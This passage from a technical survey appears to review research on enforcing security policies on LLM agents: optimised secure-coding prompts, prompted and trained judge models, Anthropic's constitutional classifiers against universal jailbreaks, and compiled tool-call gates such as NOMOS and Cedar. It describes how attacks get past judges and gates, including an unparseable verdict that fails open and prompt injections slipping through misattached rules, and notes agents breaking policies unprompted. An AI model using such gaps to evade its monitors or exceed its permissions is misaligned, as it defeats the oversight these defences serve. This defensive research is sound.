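Many of the new packages served no purpose. The paragraph required secure sessions and password hashing, and the agents often treated this as a request for a login system. In the 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users, 36 applications built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 built without it. Mead's complaint about mechanisms without stated requirements applies here. A conditional rule, such as "if the application stores passwords, hash them", might have prevented many of these additions.

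The choice of package also mattered. Twelve of the applications avoided packages that bring in vulnerable build tools, using only alternatives that did the same job, and had no high-severity package warnings. The 67 that used at least one of those packages had about five each. Andročec noticed this pattern afterwards and did not assign packages at random, but the pattern suggests that a prompt should name the library as well as the protection.

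The study's only test of function was whether each application started, and 386 of the 400 did. This test can't rule out the kind of lost function that Farinha found.

### Searching for a better prompt

A program can also write the constraint. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a system prompt that leads a given model to write fewer flawed programs. Its input is MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, so the threats are the same for every application.

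For each weakness, a language model writes innocent requests that could lead to it, such as a request for a function that looks up a user in a database. The system removes any mention of attacks from these requests, then keeps the ones for which the coding model produces code that Semgrep, a static analyser, flags.

Next, the system repeatedly rewrites these requests into new ones. If the current request is $x$ and the rewrite is $x'$, it accepts the rewrite with probability

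$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p_{\mathrm{fail}}(x')}{p_{\mathrm{fail}}(x)}\right\}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{fail}}$ is the estimated chance that the coding model's answer contains a flagged weakness. If the current request fails 60% of the time, the system always accepts a rewrite that fails 80% of the time, and it accepts one that fails 30% of the time in half of the cases. The search therefore spends most of its effort on requests that cause trouble, but it can still move through easier ones to reach new kinds of request. This produced a collection of 80,000 requests.

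Finally, an optimiser called GEPA looks for the system prompt $I$ with the lowest total failure rate over the collection $\mathcal{P}$:

$$I^* = \arg\min_I \sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} p_{\mathrm{fail}}(I, x)$$

The optimiser tries a prompt on some of the requests, then gives a language model the flagged lines and the names of their weaknesses. That model proposes a revised prompt, and the optimiser keeps the best candidates. The search costs about $150 for each coding model.

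On new requests, the optimised prompts reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, and programs passed their unit tests about as often as before. According to *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, Semgrep flagged an average of 20.1% of test-passing programs when the prompt asked for secure code and listed the weaknesses, and 11.8% with the optimised prompts. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 15.8% and 10.1%. The prompts also helped on 203 tasks from real coding sessions that were not used in the optimisation.

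These are good results for a method that needs so few resources, but they do not establish that the code became safer. Semgrep both guided the search and graded the outcome, so a prompt that teaches a model to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises would score just as well as one that makes the code safer. The unit tests cannot distinguish these cases either, because the language model that wrote them was instructed not to test security, and nobody attacked the programs.

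The hand-written prompts used for comparison were also rather weak. The one labelled "secure" is a request for production code without debugging traces, with no mention of security. The experiment doesn't include a list of concrete protections like Andročec's, so it's unclear how much the search improves on carefully written rules.

The optimised prompts reduced every kind of weakness except code injection and missing authentication. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file of code may not capture. Unlike a list of common weaknesses, a threat model would record such decisions, for example which functions only a logged-in administrator may use.

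Developers can combine an optimised prompt with a scanner. Einstein and colleagues also sent Semgrep's warnings back to the model and let it try again. With the optimised prompt, a few attempts could leave fewer flagged programs than 30 attempts with any of the hand-written prompts. The scanner checks the code independently, and the prompt reduces how often the code needs correcting.

### From generated code to agents

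A failure rate of 10% may be tolerable for a first draft of code, which a developer can scan before release, but unacceptable for an agent that makes payments or sends emails that nobody can recall.

The number of rules also matters more for agents, since a single prompt may have to cover every task the agent could receive. If $n$ rules apply to a task and the model follows each independently with probability $p$, it follows all of them with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, that is 90% for 10 rules and 61% for 50. These figures are only illustrative, since real lapses are unlikely to be independent and most tasks involve only a few of the rules. But they show that a model that almost always follows each rule can still often break at least one.

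Adding rules can also lower $p$. In Farinha's experiment on short Python tasks, the requirements tool returned at least 45,000 characters per request. In 41 of 59 sessions, the coding agent's software saved this output to a file, and the agent read only part of it. A long list can still miss the rule that matters. In one BaxBench scenario, the tool returned 41 requirements, but none covered text patterns that take extremely long to evaluate, and the program failed the test for that weakness. The model passed with the shorter reminder that named the weakness.

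This is a reason to use the threat model to shorten the prompt. If an agent has no payment tool, its prompt doesn't need rules about payments. In another of Farinha's experiments, a separate agent reviewed the requirements for each task and typically kept 18 of 39. That saves space, but if the agent drops a constraint by mistake, nobody notices, so the developer should record what it dropped and why.

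Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. GPT-5 did so in Hong and colleagues' prompt-only tests, and no outside attacker was behind the Hugging Face incident. A prompt derived only from attackers' goals can easily omit such cases.

A prompt can state what the agent is authorised to do as well as what it must not do. The instruction "Change only the events that the user named, and ask before changing any other" covers many mistakes that a list of attacks would miss. It also makes the agent ask more often, and some users will start approving requests without reading them. The agent will still fail to ask if it doesn't recognise that it is about to go beyond the user's request.

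## Policies applied by a second model

An agent that doesn't notice it is about to break a rule won't stop itself, even if its prompt is well written. A separate judge model may still catch the violation. The judge can be a general-purpose model given the policy in a prompt, or a model trained to apply the policy.

### From design documents to a judge's prompt

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) automate the writing of a judge's prompt. They generate it from product requirements, technical designs and prompts in an application's source code, without using a threat model. They tried the method on two internal company applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre.

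A language model first picks out the sentences that state a security rule or a limit on data and puts each rule into one of four classes.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Requests that belong to the application's job | Off-topic or malicious requests |
| Outputs | Answers that the application should give | Data leaks, toxic text |

For the HR application, a rule that the agent may only use resolved cases from the case portal counts as a permitted input, and a rule about flagging articles that contain employee identifiers as a forbidden output. Another model checks each rule and its class, and the system then attaches matching examples from the documents. Kholkar and Ahuja call the result a policy tree, and every rule in it links to its source.

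The system turns this tree into two prompts, one for a judge of inputs and one for a judge of outputs. Each prompt contains the rules, examples labelled as compliant or violating, and an instruction to act as a compliance analyst. Each judge returns a verdict and a short reason in a fixed format, so ordinary code can allow the message, block it or raise an alert.

Finally, a security engineer approves the prompts, rejects them so that the system regenerates them, or edits them directly. Direct editing is quick but leaves the tree unchanged, so the tree no longer matches the policy in use, and the next regeneration could undo the edit.

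Some of the sample verdicts for the HR judge are odd. It allows "Update my address on Workday" but blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St" because that message contains personal data, so an employee who asks for the change can't supply the new address. It also allows "Send to sample@gmail.com", on the grounds that the personal data is anonymised. A company worried about leaks has reason to look more closely at what the agent sends to an outside address.

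### Rules that never reach the judge

Kholkar and Ahuja tested the extraction by comparing its results with policies that security engineers had written. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for the HR application and 19.4% for the security-operations one. No other model found more than 17.8% of the rules for either application. The percentages are consistent with reference lists of 45 and 36 rules, which would mean o1 missed 21 rules for the HR application and 29 for the security-operations one.

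The o1 model also extracted rules that the engineers had not listed. Its recall and F1-score for the security-operations application imply that only about 27% of the rules it extracted were in the reference policy. Its F1-score for forbidden inputs, which include malicious requests, was zero in both applications, so it never both found such a rule and classified it correctly. Newer models would probably do better, but they may still miss rules.

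Kholkar and Ahuja then tested the judges on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application, including some attacks.

| Judge | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security-operations inputs | Security-operations outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

They describe GPT-4o's accuracy as highly effective for a first line of defence because, they say, the judge stops a large share of bad inputs before they reach the agent. But accuracy doesn't measure that share. If half the inputs were violations, a judge with 70% accuracy might catch all of them and block 60% of legitimate requests, or catch only 40% of them and block no legitimate requests. The published results don't distinguish these cases.

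The missing rules are a bigger problem for the claim. Kholkar and Ahuja call the judge "default-deny", and if it blocked everything that no rule permits, a missing permission would only remove some function. However, a missing prohibition can let a violation through. For example, if the extraction misses the rule about employee identifiers, the judge has no stated reason to block an article that names the employee in a resolved HR case, because articles about such cases fall within the application's job.

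If the judge can catch a violation only when it has the relevant rule, the share it catches is roughly

$$r \times d$$

where $r$ is the share of rules extracted and $d$ is the share of violations caught when the rule is present. Using GPT-4o's accuracy on inputs as a stand-in for $d$, this gives 39% for HR and 14% for security operations. These numbers are only illustrative. A judge can recognise a blatant prompt injection without a specific rule, and engineers can add missing rules during review. But the engineers deployed both policies after what Kholkar and Ahuja call minimal changes, and it is hard to see how minimal changes could have restored 29 missing rules.

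A judge like this may still be useful as an extra filter in front of stronger controls, but it isn't enough as a first line of defence against violations of rules it was never given. The source links help a reviewer confirm that an extracted rule is genuine, but to find missing rules she needs a separate list of requirements to compare with the prompt. A threat model could supply that list.

### Training a judge on executed tool calls

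A developer can train a judge on tool calls that obey or break a policy, instead of relying on a prompt alone. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) generates such examples by running the calls in simulated applications. The attacker considered in the paper writes the user's request but cannot change the policy, the tool descriptions or the state that the judge sees. This covers a malicious user, but not an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation.

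The process starts from ten families of policy templates, such as limits on amounts, forbidden time windows and access only to one's own records. For a banking application, a template might become "Each transfer must not exceed \$500". One language model writes a request meant to produce a call that either breaks or obeys this rule. Another model, which does not see the policy, acts as the agent and proposes a call.

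The system executes the call against a database that it can reset, discards calls that fail or don't match the request, and labels the rest. It labels the call that the agent actually made, because the agent may not do what the request intended. A call breaks the policy if

$$\mathrm{tool} \notin T \;\;\lor\;\; \exists \phi \in C:\, \neg\phi(\mathrm{args}, s) \;\;\lor\;\; \mathrm{res} \not\subseteq R$$

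Here $T$ is the set of permitted tools, $C$ the set of conditions on the call's arguments and the current state $s$, $\mathrm{res}$ the resources that the call uses, and $R$ the permitted resources. Every violating call in the tests uses a permitted tool, so a judge can't succeed just by recognising forbidden tools.

Shang and colleagues used 698 scenarios for training and 254 for testing. Of the test scenarios, 187 came from groups that also appear in training and 67 came from new groups. They trained the judge, Qwen3-14B, for ten rounds. In each round, the attacker model wrote new requests using a collection of attack strategies, which grew from 18 to 25 during training. The judge then learned from equal numbers of violating and compliant calls, including calls it had misjudged.

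The table gives results for familiar groups first and new groups second.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a prompted judge | 10.5% / 14.5% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as a judge, before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
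| Qwen3-14B as a judge, after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained judge reduced attack success by 44% and 40% in relative terms compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The judges in this comparison filtered calls from an agent that had not seen the policy. Most developers would presumably give the policy to both the agent and the judge, but the comparison doesn't include that set-up.

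A large part of the gain from training came from a change in how firmly the judge responded. The judge can let a call pass, flag it at one of three intermediate levels, or block it, and the table counts only a block as stopping the call. If a request for verification is also counted as stopping the call, the untrained judge lets through 3.2% of attacks in the familiar groups and refuses 14.6% of harmless requests. The trained judge's figures are then 3.0% and 12.5%, so training still helps, but much less. A developer who could accept more refusals would get most of the protection from a stricter threshold alone.

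The choice of test cases also limits what the results show. Shang and colleagues want a judge for policies that nobody has turned into code, but they kept only test cases that an executable check could decide. They therefore tested the judge on the kinds of rule that least need one, such as a cap on transfers, and its results may not carry over to a rule about what counts as private. They also didn't compare the judge with a complete set of coded checks.

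Some templates are weaker than their names suggest. For example, the "dual approval" rule only requires a value in the call's approval field, which the agent can fill in itself.

The judge did worse on VIOLA, a separate collection of recorded runs by groups of agents. Training reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.1% to 18.8%, but the trained judge blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 compliant runs, compared with 11 before training. Eighteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, but false alarms add up over long runs. A run in this collection has about 15 calls, so a judge that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless calls would interrupt about 54% of compliant runs ($1 - 0.95^{15}$) if its errors are independent.

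### From a misuse threat model to a trained classifier

Anthropic's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons starts from a threat model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider a non-expert who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon. They argue that this person needs detailed answers to the vast majority of his questions, and that the answers must be reliable because he can't check them. The defence must therefore prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain.

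On this threat model, even a leaky filter can be valuable. In a simplified calculation, Sharma and colleagues suppose that the attacker must complete 50 steps and has a 95% chance of succeeding at each with an unguarded model. With the filter, he gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial answer, which gives him a 50% chance, the other 40%. His chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing the process falls from

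$$0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.77^{50} \approx 0.0002\%$$

Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration. Real steps are not independent, because someone who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it at every step. Someone who fails at a step can also ask again. The argument also doesn't apply to an email assistant that must not leak customer records, since one successful attack may cause the whole loss.

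Sharma and colleagues write the policy as a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the harmful categories follow the stages of the threat, from acquiring the most restricted chemicals to producing, formulating and delivering them. They also include evading the controls on these chemicals. The harmless categories include school chemistry and household products, as well as phishing and other crimes, because this classifier is only supposed to detect chemical-weapons content.

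A model trained to be helpful, but given no safety training, then writes questions and answers for each category, and another model filters out accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier updates its score with each token, so it can stop an answer before it is complete. Including the harmless categories in the training data improved robustness by over 40%, presumably because a classifier that separates the categories better can be stricter without refusing ordinary requests more often.

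The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot almost unusable. A later version, trained on the chemical-weapons constitution, refused only about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 (0.38 percentage points) and increased computation by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

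Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs can miss harmful answers whose meaning depends on the question. For example, an attacker can ask the model to call a dangerous chemical a "food flavoring", and the answer may then look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers.

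To reduce the cost, they had a cheaper classifier screen all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. If these cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the cheap classifier passes on a share $e$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

With $c_1 = c_2/3$ and $e = 10\%$, this takes about 43% of the compute needed to run the accurate classifier every time. But the accurate classifier can't catch anything that the first one misses.

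The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reads the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. At token $t$, the probe estimates the chance of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the model's internal activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide.

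| System | Cost relative to the old pair | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then accurate one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is large and convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. The fall in refusals is more modest. In the newer comparison, the final system refuses 0.050% of the time and the old design 0.073%, a reduction of about a third. Anthropic reports a fall of 87% because it compares the new 0.050% with the 0.38% from 2025. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

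The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the old pair's rate, testers would have found between three and four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards for testers changed. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with a low-compute classifier in front, using automated tools and considerable effort.

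Specialists such as working chemists could also see far more refusals than the average over all traffic suggests. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test, but only 1.5% of chemistry questions from the easier MMLU. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

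### Capability thresholds and content policies

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI maintains a threat model for each area of severe risk, including biology and cybersecurity, and uses it to set measurable capability thresholds. OpenAI commits not to deploy models that cross these thresholds until it has built sufficient safeguards. It treated ChatGPT agent as high-capability in biology and chemistry at launch, which activated these safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

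OpenAI's content rule for biology is designed to stop the same kind of attacker as Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI aims to withhold enough detail to prevent misuse by novices. Monitors block responses that appear unsafe and trigger an automated review, with human review where needed. The rule closely matches the threat, but it is hard to check because someone still has to decide how much detail a novice could use. Anthropic's published list of chemical-weapons categories is easier for an outsider to inspect.

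OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra reached the higher "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

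The resulting policy depends on both the activity and the user. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version can help with secure code review but not with creating exploits, and trusted users in a programme called Daybreak will eventually get access to more complex workflows. A rule based only on content would be too crude, because defenders also write exploits to test whether a flaw is real. A judge that reads only the conversation can't reliably tell a defender from an attacker, so the system also needs information about the account.

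OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may still flag legitimate activity as misuse.

### Prompted and trained judges

A prompted judge is the easiest to change, since the developer only has to edit text. But a new wording can alter verdicts on rules that the developer did not mean to touch. When Shang and colleagues changed only how they asked untrained Qwen3-14B for a verdict, attack success rates in the familiar groups ranged from 16% to 24%, and refusals of harmless requests ranged from 4% to 11%. Developers should therefore repeat their tests after every edit.

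Anthropic's classifiers learn the constitution during training, so adding a category requires new examples, which a model writes, and another training run. Shang and colleagues give their judge the policy text with every call, so changing a transfer limit from \$500 to \$300 needs no retraining. They did not test the judge on new kinds of policy.

Trained judges cost less than prompted ones at high volume. A separate judge has to read the conversation again, and the conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Their trained classifiers were cheaper than every prompted judge they tried and caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Part of the saving came from model size, because they trained the small Claude 3.5 Haiku and prompted the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe is cheaper still, but it requires access to the model's internal activations,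 which a company that pays to use a model through an interface usually doesn't have.

Training a judge need not take much data. Shang and colleagues used only about 1,500 accepted examples, some of them repeated, over ten rounds. The harder part for a company would be building a simulated version of its own application to generate the examples.

Prompted judges are easier to audit than trained classifiers, particularly if every rule links to a source document, as in Policy-as-Prompt. The judge's stated reason is less useful, since it is generated text and may not reflect what determined the verdict. An auditor can read a trained classifier's constitution to learn what the developers intended, but must test the classifier to find out what it blocks.

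Errors in the training labels could teach a judge exceptions that nobody wrote into the policy. Shang and colleagues used a language model to write these labels. Their code could decide 3,036 of the examples they released, and the model's label differed from the code's on 191 of them. In 180 of those, the model labelled a call compliant when the code identified it as a violation. Yet a judge trained on labels from the code missed more violations than one trained on the language model's labels. Each training run generated its own examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels caused the difference.

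Any judge that answers in text also needs a rule for answers the software can't parse. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, the software allowed the call in such cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one unparseable answer in each test set. One such answer hardly affects a benchmark score, but in a deployed agent, an attacker could get a call allowed by confusing the judge. The surrounding code should block the call when it can't parse the answer.

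## Compiling rules into deterministic checks on tool calls

A deterministic check never produces an unparseable verdict, because program code decides each call. But somebody has to write that code and update it whenever the policy changes. Several research groups now have a language model draft the rules once, before the agent starts work, and let ordinary code enforce them. People can then inspect the rules for the model's mistakes in advance, but any mistake they miss affects every call the rule covers.

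These systems start from written policies, and none starts from a threat model.

### The four passes of NOMOS

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a policy document into a gate for tool calls. The main inputs are the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. The compiler works in four passes.

| Pass | What it does | Uses a model |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Splits the document into clauses and records where each came from | No |
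| Extract | Proposes candidate rules for each clause | Yes |
| Resolve | Repairs or rejects rules that cannot work | No |
| Materialise | Writes the remaining rules to a file, with a log of every repair and rejection | No |

Each rule lists the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks the tools while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks them until its condition holds.

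In the extract pass, the model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, and code then works out whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version that allowed free wording, some candidate rules blocked exactly the case that the policy permits. That error disappeared with the fixed list. The model reads the policy five times, and the compiler keeps only rules that appear in a majority of the readings.

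People still do much of the work. They wrote the 34 conditions for the customer-service domains, the code that evaluates each one, a table of the tools that can clear a condition, and a table of the arguments that a condition reads.

At run time, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has approved a payment has no effect. When the gate blocks a call, it returns an error with the rule and the policy sentence so that the agent can try something else.

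### The authentication deadlock

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation by looking up the user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the user is authenticated. The blocked tools include `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, the only two that can authenticate the user, so the agent could never call any tool, even though the rule is a reasonable reading of "authenticate the user before any action".

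The resolve pass finds the problem by comparing two sets. Let $T$ be the tools that a rule guards and $E$ the tools that can clear its condition. The repaired rule guards

$$T' = T \setminus E$$

The compiler removes from the guarded tools any tool that would lift the block. Here $E$ contains the two lookup tools, so the final rule leaves them open and guards ten others. If a condition needs a tool to clear it and the application has no such tool, the compiler rejects the rule, since the block could never end. It also rejects a rule with no tools left to guard. The compiler does all this without a model or a theorem prover.

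The quality of the repair depends on the table behind $E$. If the table had omitted the lookup by name and postcode, the compiler would have kept that tool blocked, and customers who couldn't give an email address would have got no help. The check also covers only one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues built a file with two rules, one of which guards the tool needed to clear the other, and the file loaded without errors or warnings.

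### Defects in the extracted rules

The table shows what happened to the candidates. Repaired candidates stay in the process, so the rows do not simply add up to the total.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five readings | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the tools that would clear it (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation rule also guards read-only tools (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
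| No tool in the application can clear the condition (rejected) | 5 | 0 |
| Rule applies to all tools and cannot be narrowed (rejected) | 11 | 2 |
| **Defective candidates** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
| Too few readings agree (rejected) | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Duplicates account for 42 of the 69 dropped airline candidates and 45 of the 48 dropped retail ones, because five readings of the same document produce the same rule several times. The last row therefore doesn't show that the model got most of its rules wrong.

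The defects still matter. In a separate test, when Yu and colleagues drew a new set of candidates with all the checks switched off, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. None of the candidates in the table named a nonexistent tool, so a check for invented names would have found nothing. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run, although the airline application has no authentication tool.

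Most of these defects make the gate block too much, which a developer would probably notice during the first test conversation. Defects that make it block too little are harder to spot. In the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, a prohibition has no effect if the tool lacks the argument that the condition reads, so a rule attached to the wrong tool never blocks anything. Some prompt injections got through this way until the team added a check for this defect.

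### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can pass every check in the resolve pass and still contradict the policy it came from. A telecom company's policy included the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", but the compiler produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time the agent should send one. The rule passes because it refers to real tools and its condition can change.

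To find such errors, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate completed its task. They flag a pair of a rule and a tool if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the agent's calls to that tool. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests but none of the 44 calls to the tool that reactivates a phone line, so the developer can detach it from the payment-request tool and keep it on the reactivation tool.

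Replay needs no new test cases and no model. Its weakness is that a rule that is wrong only some of the time can stay below the threshold. No airline or retail rule reached 90%, yet at least one of them is wrong. The rule compiled from the airline policy's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" blocks the tool that changes flights. But this tool also changes the cabin class, and the policy allows basic-economy passengers to upgrade if they keep their flights, so the rule blocks some upgrades that it should allow.

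The team found this error by showing a stronger model the full policy and the refused calls, then checking its objections against the transcripts. The hand-written rules they used to count violations contained the same error. In one comparison, the hand-written airline rules agreed with all 228 refusals by the compiled rules, but this was weak evidence that the refusals were correct because both sets were based on the same misreading of one sentence.

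### Results on customer service

With a small open model, gemma-4-26B, as the agent, the gate sharply reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke a policy rule. The size of the reduction depends on how strictly one reads a clause that requires the user's explicit confirmation before any change to the database. On a strict reading, every change needs its own "yes", while on a looser one, a single "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced.

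| | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one "yes" per change | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Airline, one "yes" per announced batch | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail, one "yes" per change | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Retail, one "yes" per announced batch | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The gate helps under both readings, but almost half of the airline violations and more than half of the retail ones count as violations only under the strict reading. For example, if a customer agrees to two cancellations with one "yes", the second counts as a violation under the strict reading, though the customer might not consider it one.

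The gate enforces the strict reading, which can block a booking the customer has already confirmed. In one recorded conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked it because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent apologised and passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this behaviour, arguing that a silent retry can differ from what the customer approved. A narrower rule could let the agent repeat exactly the same booking.

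Task success did not fall much. On the airline tasks it rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance. The estimated probability of completing a task in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, a statistically significant increase. Retail success went from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be chance. A judge model used in place of the gate did about as well on the airline tasks, but it needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations and made the conversations 74% longer.

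Part of the airline gain probably comes from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without it. The effect is clearer in a second experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, where airline success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% although the agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. At least 89 of the 117 successful conversations therefore involved no change to the database, and a gate that blocked every change would have done well on those tasks too. The retail result is better evidence that the gate can separate good changes from bad ones, because the agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it and broke far fewer rules.

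Most of the remaining violations come from gaps in the translation. Of the 40 retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One limits where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written rules also missed these violations until an audit of 160 calls found the gap. Correcting it raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. There may be more such gaps, because the compiler proposed rules for only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the 12 in the retail policy. If the hand-written rules also omit a clause, violations of it are not blocked or counted.

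The paper prints the rules in full, but outsiders can't repeat the compilation because the team's company has not released the compiler.

### From a hazard analysis to Cedar rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock compile policies into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that permit it. Their input includes the 88-rule medical-records policy that Hong and colleagues generated partly with an automated STPA tool. Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to covering every step from hazard analysis to enforcement.

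The pipeline first builds a schema from the tool definitions. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then writes candidate rules from the schema, the policy and the agent's instructions. The schema declares the kinds of request Cedar will receive and the fields a rule can test, so a rule that tests an undeclared field fails validation. But the schema printed in the paper declares only some of the tools' arguments. Several rules instead search the arguments as plain text, and the schema cannot be used to check that text.

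Two critics review the candidate rules and send their objections back to the generator for another attempt. The hard critic is ordinary software that checks the syntax and schema, and uses Cedar's analysis tools to look for rules that can never apply or that conflict. In the soft critic, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, makes two passes to judge whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. Only the soft critic looks for translation errors, and it relies on a language model reading the same sentences as the generator.

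A lot of the logic is also outside Cedar. Cedar doesn't store earlier calls, so separate Python code reads the conversation and supplies facts such as "the user has confirmed this write". For example, the policy requires an allergy check before the agent orders medication. The Cedar rule tests a true-or-false value, which the Python code sets by searching the user's messages for words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none". Cedar's tools can analyse the rule, but they can't determine whether anyone checked the patient's allergies.

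Each rule includes a reference to the policy section or program code it came from. This helps an auditor trace the rule to its source, but not to the hazard the rule was meant to prevent.

### What the block rate measures

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from Hong and colleagues' experiments instead of running an agent with these rules switched on. They counted a run as blocked if Cedar would have denied at least one call. The table gives the results for ordinary tasks, in which nobody was trying to manipulate the agent. The last column follows from the other two by subtraction.

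| Agent's tools in the recorded runs | All runs blocked | Runs with a write blocked | Runs without a write blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 91 of 300 (30%) | 89 of 89 (100%) | 2 of 211 (1%) |
| Specific tools | 173 of 300 (58%) | 79 of 84 (94%) | 94 of 216 (44%) |
| Specific tools with Hong and colleagues' checks | 167 of 300 (56%) | 85 of 86 (99%) | 82 of 214 (38%) |

The paper presents the high rates for runs that include a write as its strongest result and attributes them to broader coverage. Hong and colleagues had written checks for only 23 of the 88 rules, so a system that covers more of the policy should find more violations.

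That is a possible explanation, but the numbers fit a less flattering one equally well. Suppose a share $v$ of the runs contains a real violation, the rules catch a share $c$ of those, and they also block a share $f$ of the runs that contain none. The block rate is then

$$B = v\,c + (1 - v)\,f$$

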